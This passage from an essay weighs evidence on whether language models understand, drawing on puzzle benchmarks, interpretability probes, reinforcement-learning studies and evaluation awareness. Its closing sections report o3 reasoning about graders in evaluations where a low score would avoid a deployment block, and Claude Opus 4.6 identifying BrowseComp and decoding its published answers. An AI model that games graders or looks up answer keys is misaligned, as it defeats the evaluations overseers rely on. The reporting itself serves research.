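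Whether the collapse counts against understanding depends on what one means by the word. It counts against understanding in the sense of reliable performance, which is what matters to Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose group has published similar results. He told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whatever they call it. The collapse is much weaker evidence that the models don't grasp why the algorithm works. People who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, although they could look at the disks and notice it.

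### Right answers from unintended rules

Making a puzzle larger tests how well a model carries out a method, but doesn't reveal what the method is. For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute asked models to state the method they used on 480 puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles involve 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or same and different. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models usually received them as tables of digits, with each digit standing for a color.

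The models had to give both a grid and a rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. One researcher judged each rule, another reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreements. As a check, four judges sorted 192 of the rules separately, and pairs of judges agreed about 85% of the time on average.

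In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 gave that rule, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a different one: sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their color, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the digits are arbitrary labels, and it produced the wrong answer on the new grid. In other cases, an unintended rule happened to produce the right answer.

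| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

So o3 slightly outscored people, but more of its correct answers came from rules that might fail on another grid. This difference is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be about 26%, almost the same as for o3. People also didn't see digits, which might have led them to rules like Gemini's. The models' rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same group every time in only about 55% of cases.

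When the models received pictures instead of digits, the pattern reversed, and accuracy understated o3's abstract reasoning ability. With Python tools, o3 produced the correct grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often understood what to do and then misread the picture or drew the wrong grid.

The researchers also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in two sets of harder puzzles from the ARC-AGI series, which leaves every puzzle logically the same. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on one set and from 23% to 15% on the other, averaged over two runs. This is good evidence that the model's ability depends partly on a familiar format. The symbols may also divide into tokens less conveniently than digits do, which would make the grids harder to read. But most of the ability survived, since accuracy on the easier set was still more than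 four-fifths of what it was with digits.

Another way to test whether a model has the right rule is to make it apply the rule many times. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested several open reasoning models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

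If the model had either mastered each rule or missed it entirely, it would have solved all ten grids in 63% of the puzzles. If its chance of solving each grid had been 63% in every puzzle, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The actual figure is between the two, so the model seems to have mastered some rules and grasped many others only partially or unreliably. Careless errors also lower the figure, because a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

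High consistency doesn't prove general understanding. The researchers trained a network with only 18 million parameters on 24 examples of every puzzle, and it solved all ten grids for 58% of the puzzles. Its training covered each rule in advance, whereas the reasoning models had to infer each rule from three examples.

### ARC-AGI

ConceptARC is a simpler benchmark based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. François Chollet introduced the original in 2019 to measure how well a system can work out a new rule from a few examples, without relying on knowledge of a subject. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1. It scored 88% with far more computation, making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and giving its most common answer. Chollet called o3's performance "a genuine breakthrough".

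The preview's training had included many of the public ARC puzzles. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that was not directly trained on ARC and used less computation per puzzle. It scored 53% at medium effort, but less than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025. Scores on that set rose quickly. GPT-5.2 reached 23% on its public puzzles, also at medium effort, so a failure on one version of a test is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

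A third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to form a theory about how things work and test it by acting. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that at least two people without special training solved each of the 135 environments. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but didn't settle on it. In one environment, GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

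Some of the difficulty comes from how the test is run. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action when it could keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, as it does in OpenAI's own products. With this and a second setting changed, its score tripled. A solver that loses its earlier reasoning after every move will do badly at forming a theory, however well it reasons, so a low score can reflect the test as well as the model, as with Apple's river crossings.

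### Questions that are easy for people

The latest evidence on simple mistakes comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that tested 18 recent models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. Each model answered every question six times.

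The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. By this standard, the same five models averaged 86%.

Much of that drop would happen to any solver that sometimes errs. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, 16 independent tries at 97.8% each would succeed only

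$$0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$$

of the time, yet it scored 92.4%. It did better than independent slips predict because its mistakes were concentrated. It got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right every time. Its remaining failures are therefore mostly fixed blind spots. Weaker models were less predictable. Across all 18, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

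Models did about as well on the variants as on the originals, and missing one question in a group was only weakly related to missing the others. But a small change could still have a large effect. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

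Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. A model can catch a slip in a calculation by reasoning longer, but longer reasoning can't do much if the model has misread the picture.

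The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the test is a collection of likely weak spots rather than a fair sample of easy tasks. They also kept only groups whose original question at least three out of four people had solved. Even so, people working without tools answered just 91% of those originals correctly. The best models therefore made fewer mistakes than people on questions chosen to be hard for models and easy for people. The researchers didn't test people's consistency, but if errors were independent, someone who was right 91% of the time would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about one time in five.

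### Whether uneven ability counts against understanding

People make mistakes in things they understand. A mathematician who adds up a restaurant bill incorrectly still knows how to add. Beger and colleagues use a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. If we apply this distinction to people, we should apply it to models too.

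It is hard to decide which errors are only slips. People tend to slip more often when a task is long or tiring, and they can usually recognize their slips afterward. Models' errors follow a different pattern. In the Google study, the kinds of question that people found hardest tended to be the ones that models found easiest, and vice versa. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures.

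A different pattern doesn't imply a lack of understanding. Someone with poor eyesight may miscount the mugs in a photograph and still know what counting is, so most of the errors in the Google study are weak evidence about reasoning. But the different pattern does mean that a model needs to be tested on easy problems even if it succeeds on hard ones.

Some errors are stronger evidence against understanding because they depend on features unrelated to the problem's logic. In about 8% of the wrong answers in the Google study, the model answered a more familiar question than the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though a crucial detail had been changed. The retrieval view predicts such errors, but people make them too. When the researchers asked about an event that had never happened, three out of four people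 named a real treaty. The models made these errors in less than 1% of all attempts, even on questions selected to cause them.

GPT-5.2's loss of accuracy when it saw symbols instead of digits is stronger evidence that it depends on how a problem is written, because the change made it fail a substantial share of the puzzles it could otherwise solve. Repeating the test on the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be more informative still. If the gap between digits and symbols narrowed, the training would have made the model's method more general. If accuracy rose but the gap widened, the model would mainly have become better at a familiar format.

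## What the models represent internally

The faulty carrying rule and the correct one give the same answer to about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums. Anyone who could inspect the rule itself wouldn't need to search for the sums where the two rules differ. Researchers can do something similar with models whose parameters are public, since they can record every number the network computes, but it is harder to work out what the numbers mean.

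### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a layer's activations, a vector $h$. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on examples where they know the right value, then test the probe on new ones. If it predicts well, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

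The network may still not use that information. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that several different descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, give an example from small language models that they trained to play tic-tac-toe. When they showed the models boards that can't occur in a legal game, probes distinguished these from legal boards perfectly, but the models responded with ordinary moves.

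To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes a common method, activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a problem it gets right and on an altered version it gets wrong, then copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the right answer returns, that activation carried information the model needed. A large enough disturbance of any kind can change an answer, so a good experiment also includes controls that copy activations from unrelated inputs or shift activations in random directions.

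One activation rarely explains a whole behavior, so researchers also look for circuits, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as graphs of how a network's components causally interact across layers.

### Othello boards and school mathematics

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. Probes could still recover the position of the discs from the model's activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a disc of the opposite color, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that the model was using its record of the board to predict moves.

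A year later, Tian Ye, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems that included many irrelevant quantities. Before a model wrote the first line of its solution, probes could identify which quantities the answer required, so the model had done some planning that wasn't visible in the solution. This evidence is weaker than the Othello result because it comes mainly from probes.

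Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning. Training to predict text was enough to produce a record of the board and a plan for a solution, as one would expect on the selection view.

Vafa and colleagues found that a model's internal record of an Othello board can be incomplete. When they further trained several kinds of Othello model to write out the whole board, the models often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models had apparently kept enough of the board to predict the next move. What they kept was still useful for other tasks. After further training to judge which player had more discs, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had never learned to predict Othello moves.

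### Two-step recall and addition in Claude

In 2025 Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model without an extended reasoning mode. The method replaces parts of the network with an approximation built from interpretable features, then traces how the features affect one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had first identified the state and then its capital, without writing down the state.

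The same work found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using parallel calculations. When the researchers asked how it got 95, Claude wrongly said it had used the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It presumably learned that explanation from text about arithmetic, but it developed its actual method separately, as a by-product of learning to predict sums.

### Planets without Newton

A model can also predict well without the internal model that a scientist would expect. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Newton's law explains these orbits through the force between the sun and a planet:

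$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had organized its knowledge around this law, it should have learned to predict forces from a few examples, but it did badly. The researchers then trained it on more forces and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

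They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the rest, and mostly did so poorly. They had certainly seen Newton's law in training, so they failed because they didn't recognize that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and writing out 450 numbers is difficult even without the physics.

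Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the orbit model's failure to how its input encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbors. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, with added noise, and varied how many past positions the network could see. The table gives the $R^2$ of the best probes.

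| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continued along it. Given only two positions, it represented the force. The network with the long history also predicted orbits more accurately, so its training did not favor Newton's explanation over Kepler's. An ellipse is also a compact model, but it is useful for answering fewer questions.

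Probe figures of about 0.9 do not show that a network relies mainly on what the probe reads. Force and shape are related, so a probe can read each fairly easily from a network that seems to rely mainly on the other. Liu and colleagues ran no interventions to confirm which one each network used.

### How much reinforcement learning changes the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the parameters, or weights, of ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. The training changed between 4% and 32% of each model's weights, including 14% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whereas supervised fine-tuning typically changed 85% to 94%.

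When the researchers repeated one training run and let only the weights that had changed the first time change again, the result was almost identical to the original trained model. It scored 72.2% on a set of competition problems, compared with 69.8% for the original. They think so few weights changed mainly because the model learned from text close to what it would write anyway. Rounding may also contribute. The models store weights in a 16-bit format in which a number near 0.05 can change only in steps of about 0.00024, so smaller shifts would not change the stored value.

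The changes are sparse, but not simple in the mathematical sense. The change $\Delta W$ to a matrix of weights is a sum of terms:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\mathsf T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\mathsf T} + \dots$$

Each term measures how far the layer's input points in one direction, $v_i$, and adds a corresponding amount of another direction, $u_i$, to the output. The number of terms is the rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found ranks above 99% of the maximum. But much of the benefit may come from the first and largest term. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, cite earlier work in which this term alone gave a model nearly all the improvement in reasoning. In their own experiments, they discarded all but the largest term every ten training steps. The model earned lower rewards in training, but its accuracy on new problems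 was only slightly lower.

"Low-rank" therefore describes where the benefit lies, with two qualifications. The largest term is such a small part of the total change that researchers have to scale it up before it has much effect. Discarding the other terms also usually made models worse at following instructions and answering general knowledge questions.

Such a small change could create a new ability, not just select among existing ones. For example, if a network has one circuit for factoring polynomials and another for finding the common factors in two lists, changing a few weights so that the first feeds the second would let the network find common divisors of polynomials, which it couldn't do before. A change of the same size could instead improve selection by making the network use factoring more often, so counting the changed weights wouldn't distinguish the two. Reordering the neurons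 in a layer even changes nearly all its weights without changing what the model does. Also, 14% of R1-Zero is about 94 billion weights, far more than most models in these experiments have in total.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares circuits instead of weights. After reinforcement learning on a new task, a model's circuit for the original task still contained about 68% of the same attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. After supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 52%. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because each circuit contained about half of all the heads. Two unrelated circuits of the same sizes would share 51% in the reinforcement learning case and 46% in the fine-tuning case.

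### Turning a thinking mode back on

The best causal evidence about what reinforcement learning changes comes from *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Zhu and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of thought before its solution. In non-thinking mode, the prompt includes an empty thinking block, so the model starts on the solution at once. Developers often apply reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode and report better reasoning. Zhu and colleagues asked whether the model learns new ways to solve problems or just recovers behavior from its thinking mode.

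Researchers trained three models with GRPO. With thinking mode off, the largest, which has 8 billion parameters, improved from 17% to 43% accuracy on 90 AIME problems. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the average number of reflective expressions such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Training moved the model's activations 56% of the way to those of thinking mode along the direction that separates the two modes, but it also moved them about as far in other directions.

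To test whether this shift caused the improvement, the researchers exchanged activations between the original and trained models. For each layer, they picked eight directions that best captured the difference between the modes, using only the original model and training problems. While one model wrote a response, the other processed the same text, and at every token the researchers applied

$$h_{\text{writer}} \leftarrow h_{\text{writer}} + QQ^{\mathsf T}\,(h_{\text{other}} - h_{\text{writer}})$$

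where the columns of $Q$ are the eight directions. This replaces the writer's activations along those directions with the other model's and leaves the rest alone. As controls, they did the same with the eight directions in which activations vary most and with eight random ones. Each model had two attempts at each problem, and the table converts the reported accuracies into correct answers out of 180.

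| Directions exchanged | Trained model, with the original's activations | Original model, with the trained model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 34 |
| Eight that separate the modes | 44 | 54 |
| Eight with the most variation | 65 | 44 |
| Eight random | 75 | 38 |

Training added 40 correct answers, and restoring the original activations in eight directions removed 30 of them, or 75%. Putting the trained model's activations into the original model in the same directions added 20 correct answers, or 50% of the gain from training. Disrupting the model could explain the loss, but not this improvement. The percentages are approximate, since a difference of five answers would change them by 12.5 points.

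The researchers then identified the attention heads that attend most to the empty thinking block. When they blocked the top 5% from attending to it, the original model's activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode, compared with 3% when they did the same to random heads. Copying the output of just one strongly attending head from the trained model into the original reproduced 44% of the shift that training had caused. So training had largely weakened the signal that kept the model out of thinking mode.

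When the researchers tripled the change that training had made to the weights, about half of the responses contained the marker that closes a thinking block, though no block was open. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 responses with thinking mode off. The highest accuracy at any multiple they tried was 72%, just below the original model's 74% in thinking mode.

GRPO does not directly reward either mode, but among attempts at the same problem, the correct ones resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than the wrong ones did. A single trial update based on these attempts moved the model toward thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group of attempts, the update moved the model slightly away from thinking mode.

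This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model by selecting an ability it already has. But Qwen3 was not a base model when the experiment began. Ye and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen3 models had acquired reasoning from larger models trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how the ability first arose. Training could also improve the model easily, because a much better mode was already available.

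### Whether training adds new concepts

Nagar and Tan looked for new concepts in models that had not already learned to reason at length. They trained three instruction-following models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe. Accuracy rose from at most 8% to between 27% and 76%, depending on the model and the format. In the best model, probes could already identify whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly before training. The probe score for the strategic situation, such as having to block, was 0.86 both before and after training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score for symmetry stayed at about 0.68.

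The researchers conclude that the training added no concepts and only made the model rely more on information in the prompt. The first claim is well supported for the concepts they tested, but the second goes too far, because the turn and stage of the game aren't enough to identify a good move. On boards with at least five legal moves, the model picked a best move 64% of the time, compared with 39% for random legal moves, so it must have computed something about the position. Patching also supports this. When the researchers copied late-layer activations from one board to another, the model switched to the first board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board.

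Other comparisons also found little change in what models represent internally. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training and found that probes for reasoning mistakes became no more accurate. But the model's own accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked interpretable features in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The features that grew stronger during training mostly concerned layout and notation, such as breaks between steps. Adding them to the starting model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. This score counted only correct answers in the right format. Accuracy changed much less when any format was accepted, so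 the features mainly helped the model present answers it could already find. After 2,000 more steps of training, accuracy with any format accepted rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting can't explain.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves that rewarding only final answers can teach a simplified one-layer transformer a general method for following a path through a network of points, one point at a time. The method works on longer paths than those in training. The proof requires enough easy examples with short paths, and without them learning becomes infeasible. So reinforcement learning can in principle produce an interpretable algorithm, though a one-layer network is much simpler than a language model.

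### How much of a model these methods explain

Most of these models are small, and all the before-and-after comparisons use models with public parameters. R1-Zero is about 84 times larger than the largest model in the exchange experiment. A method that explains how an 8-billion-parameter model answers competition problems may not explain how a model produces a research proof.

A real mechanism can also explain only part of a behavior. Circuit tracing gave Anthropic's researchers a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features for arithmetic reasoning. Removing these features substantially lowered mathematical accuracy, but adding them to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain as it writes, which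 a fixed change to the activations can't supply. Nagar and Tan's probes, which read only the last token of the prompt, would miss anything a model works out during its chain of thought.

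## Whether models can work out how a test was built, and what that shows

In their chains of thought, reasoning models sometimes guess who made the test they are taking, what it is for and how it is scored, and occasionally a model correctly names the benchmark. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model recognizes that it is probably being tested.

Evaluation awareness suggests an argument for understanding that doesn't depend on whether the model answers correctly. Suppose a prompt tells the model it is an assistant at a mine, where a safety reading is over the limit and an honest report would bring a penalty. The prompt doesn't mention an AI company. To recognize a test of honesty, the model has to notice that the temptation looks a little contrived and infer that someone outside the story arranged it. A system that merely copied text would carry on with the story, so if a model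 infers who wrote the test, how they will score it and what they hope to learn, it can't be merely copying text.

This is a convincing argument against verbatim copying, but Kambhampati's approximate retrieval isn't verbatim copying. The web contains a lot of material about testing AI, including whole benchmarks with their scoring programs. A model could blend patterns from this material into plausible remarks about a test without working anything out.

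### Imitation rewards guesses about the author

The training of a base model also gives it a reason to infer where a text comes from, because the source affects what comes next. If $s$ stands for a possible source, such as an exam or a chat, the probability of the next token is

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s P(s \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid s, x_{<t})$$

Suppose the text so far is a question about the moons of Mars. It comes either from a multiple-choice quiz, where the next token is "A" 60% of the time, or from a chat, where it is "A" 1% of the time. A model that assigns equal probability to the two sources gives "A" a probability of 30.5%. A model that identifies the quiz from its layout gives "A" a probability of 60%, so its loss when the token is "A" is 0.51 instead of 1.19.

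A network doesn't have to calculate this sum explicitly, but whatever helps it tell sources apart will lower its loss. Learning to imitate text well therefore involves learning to infer things about authors and their purposes. A model could then recognize a test because it had learned to imitate text, which weakens the contrast the argument depends on.

### Noticing a test and guessing its purpose

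Evaluation awareness can refer to several abilities, and a model may have some without the others:

- *Noticing a test.* The model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, perhaps only because the wording looks artificial.
- *Guessing its purpose.* The model works out what the test measures, such as programming skill or honesty.
- *Reasoning about the grader.* The model considers what will earn a good mark, including things the task doesn't mention.
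- *Identifying the test.* The model names the particular benchmark, which may take nothing more than memory if the questions are on the web.

Joe Needham and colleagues measured the first two abilities in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half came from tests and half from real use, and each half contained equal numbers of chats and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to get something done. Nine models and two people judged whether each transcript came from a test. The score is

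$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{a random test looks more like a test than a random real case})$$

so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o close behind. On chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for people. On agentic tasks, Gemini reached 0.95 and people 0.996. That looks like a small difference, but it means that Gemini put the wrong one first in about one pair out of 20, and people in about one out of 250.

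The models were also good at guessing a test's purpose. When told that the transcript came from a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 93% of the time and GPT-4o 89%. Without being told this, Claude was right 84% of the time, but only about half the time when it had to answer an open question with no hints.

GPT-4o wasn't trained in long reasoning, so the ability can't come from that kind of reinforcement learning alone. We would expect GPT-4o to succeed if text prediction already teaches a model to recognize sources.

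All the models said "test" too often, however, and AUROC doesn't penalize this because it depends only on the order of the judgments. The bias would matter a great deal in ordinary use, where tests are rare. Suppose a model flags 90% of tests and 20% of real conversations. When half of the transcripts are tests, as in this study, 82% of its flags are right. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, the figure is

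$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.999} \approx 0.4\%$$

The judgment that looks like knowledge in the study would be little more than a suspicion in everyday use. Asking models whether they are in a test also gives them a clue, and some explained that the question was itself a sign of a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that 12 newer models recognized tests with an AUROC above 0.75 on 13 benchmarks. It asks models whether they are being tested, because counting only unprompted mentions gives a lower bound on awareness. Models without reasoning training mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it.

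### Layout as a giveaway

Test questions tend to look alike, with lettered options and tidy instructions. In Needham and colleagues' study, some models' outputs listed formatting and artificial web pages as reasons to suspect a test. A model that relies on layout is using a shortcut, much like those in the puzzle experiments, and doesn't need a concept of an examiner to identify a test.

Probes have the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from real ones in six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that such probes may respond to a prompt's format instead of its context. One can check this by putting real requests into exam layout and rewriting test questions as casual messages, so that layout no longer indicates which prompts are tests. The second paper's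 evidence came from linear probes on one model with 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that larger models recognize only the format.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained probes on pairs that separated context from format, and the probes still found a signal of context. Format therefore seems to explain much of the apparent awareness, but not all of it.

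### Reasoning about the grader

A model that reasons about what its grader will reward comes closer to what the original argument describes. OpenAI calls this metagaming, after players of tabletop games who choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. Its March 2026 study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, defines the term broadly as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. The reasoning doesn't have to be correct or identify whether the model is in training, a test or real use.

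The study followed o3 through reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities, before any safety training. Researchers gave successive versions of the model alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of responses in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering skill, so the model had not just learned to call every test an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

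Longer reasoning doesn't explain the wider increase. In one scenario that gave the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the average length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

It is harder to tell whether o3 got better at recognizing tests or just more inclined to mention them. Leaving aside remarks made without any real recognition,

$$P(\text{mentions a test}) = P(\text{recognizes it}) \times P(\text{mentions it} \mid \text{recognizes it})$$

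The study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made o3 better at recognizing tests or more likely to mention the ones it recognized. If o3 always mentioned half of the tests it recognized, its recognition rate must have risen from 4% to about 41%. If it always recognized 41% of tests, the share of those it mentioned must have risen from about 5% to 50%. GPT-4o's good scores make the second explanation plausible. In that case, reinforcement learning would have taught o3 to bring up something it could already tell, much as the selection view would predict.

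Another comparison reveals more about what triggers the reasoning. The researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block its deployment. During training, talk of the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version. The two prompts are nearly identical except for the direction of the rule, so the model's reasoning must have depended on what the rule implied rather than on the prompt's layout.

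The model's conclusions were sometimes wrong. It might recognize an alignment test in which it was supposed to refuse dangerous instructions, then decide that following them would be rewarded. In such cases, it misunderstood what the examiner wanted.

o3's guesses about who wrote a test are hard to score. It used the word "Redwood", which could refer to the safety organization Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI". OpenAI found that o3 used the word for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so the model may not have been naming the author. In a recorded talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker describes models that call something "a Redwood task" or say they remember tasks from before, but doesn't know exactly how this arises. OpenAI suspects that some of the similar tasks o3 mentioned never existed.

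Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, though rarely. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model did not show awareness that the setting was real in any of these cases.

### Claude and BrowseComp

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude recognized the test, without being told that it was taking BrowseComp, and recovered the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports two such cases.

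In one case, Claude had already processed about 30 million tokens and made hundreds of unsuccessful searches when it began to suspect that such a specific question was artificial. It considered that the question might have no answer and might be testing whether an AI would admit defeat. It also suspected that the question came from GAIA, another benchmark, but ruled that out after checking 122 of GAIA's questions. After going through other benchmarks, it identified BrowseComp and decoded the published answers. It confirmed one of the two answers by an ordinary web search and submitted the other directly.

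News reports emphasized the decoding. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, an angry blog post, objects that the AI didn't have to break any encryption, because OpenAI had published the method and stored the key next to the answers. The scrambling could only keep the answers out of search engines. The objection is correct, so the decoding is weak evidence of intelligence.

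It doesn't apply to the steps before the decoding, because the question didn't name its benchmark. Claude could have recalled the names of benchmarks from its training, but it couldn't have ruled out GAIA by recall alone. It had to form a hypothesis, work out what evidence would count against it, and drop the hypothesis when it found that evidence. This is better evidence of inference than a correct first guess, which might just be a memory of the question.

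The behavior was also rare. Claude attempted it on 18 problems, or 1.4% of the benchmark, and failed on 16 of them for technical reasons. On four of those 16, it was so focused on finding the benchmark that it never gave a usable answer. Anthropic sees a reproducible pattern in the 18 attempts. It doesn't classify the behavior as an alignment failure, because the instructions didn't restrict how Claude could search.

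### Changing what a model believes about its grader

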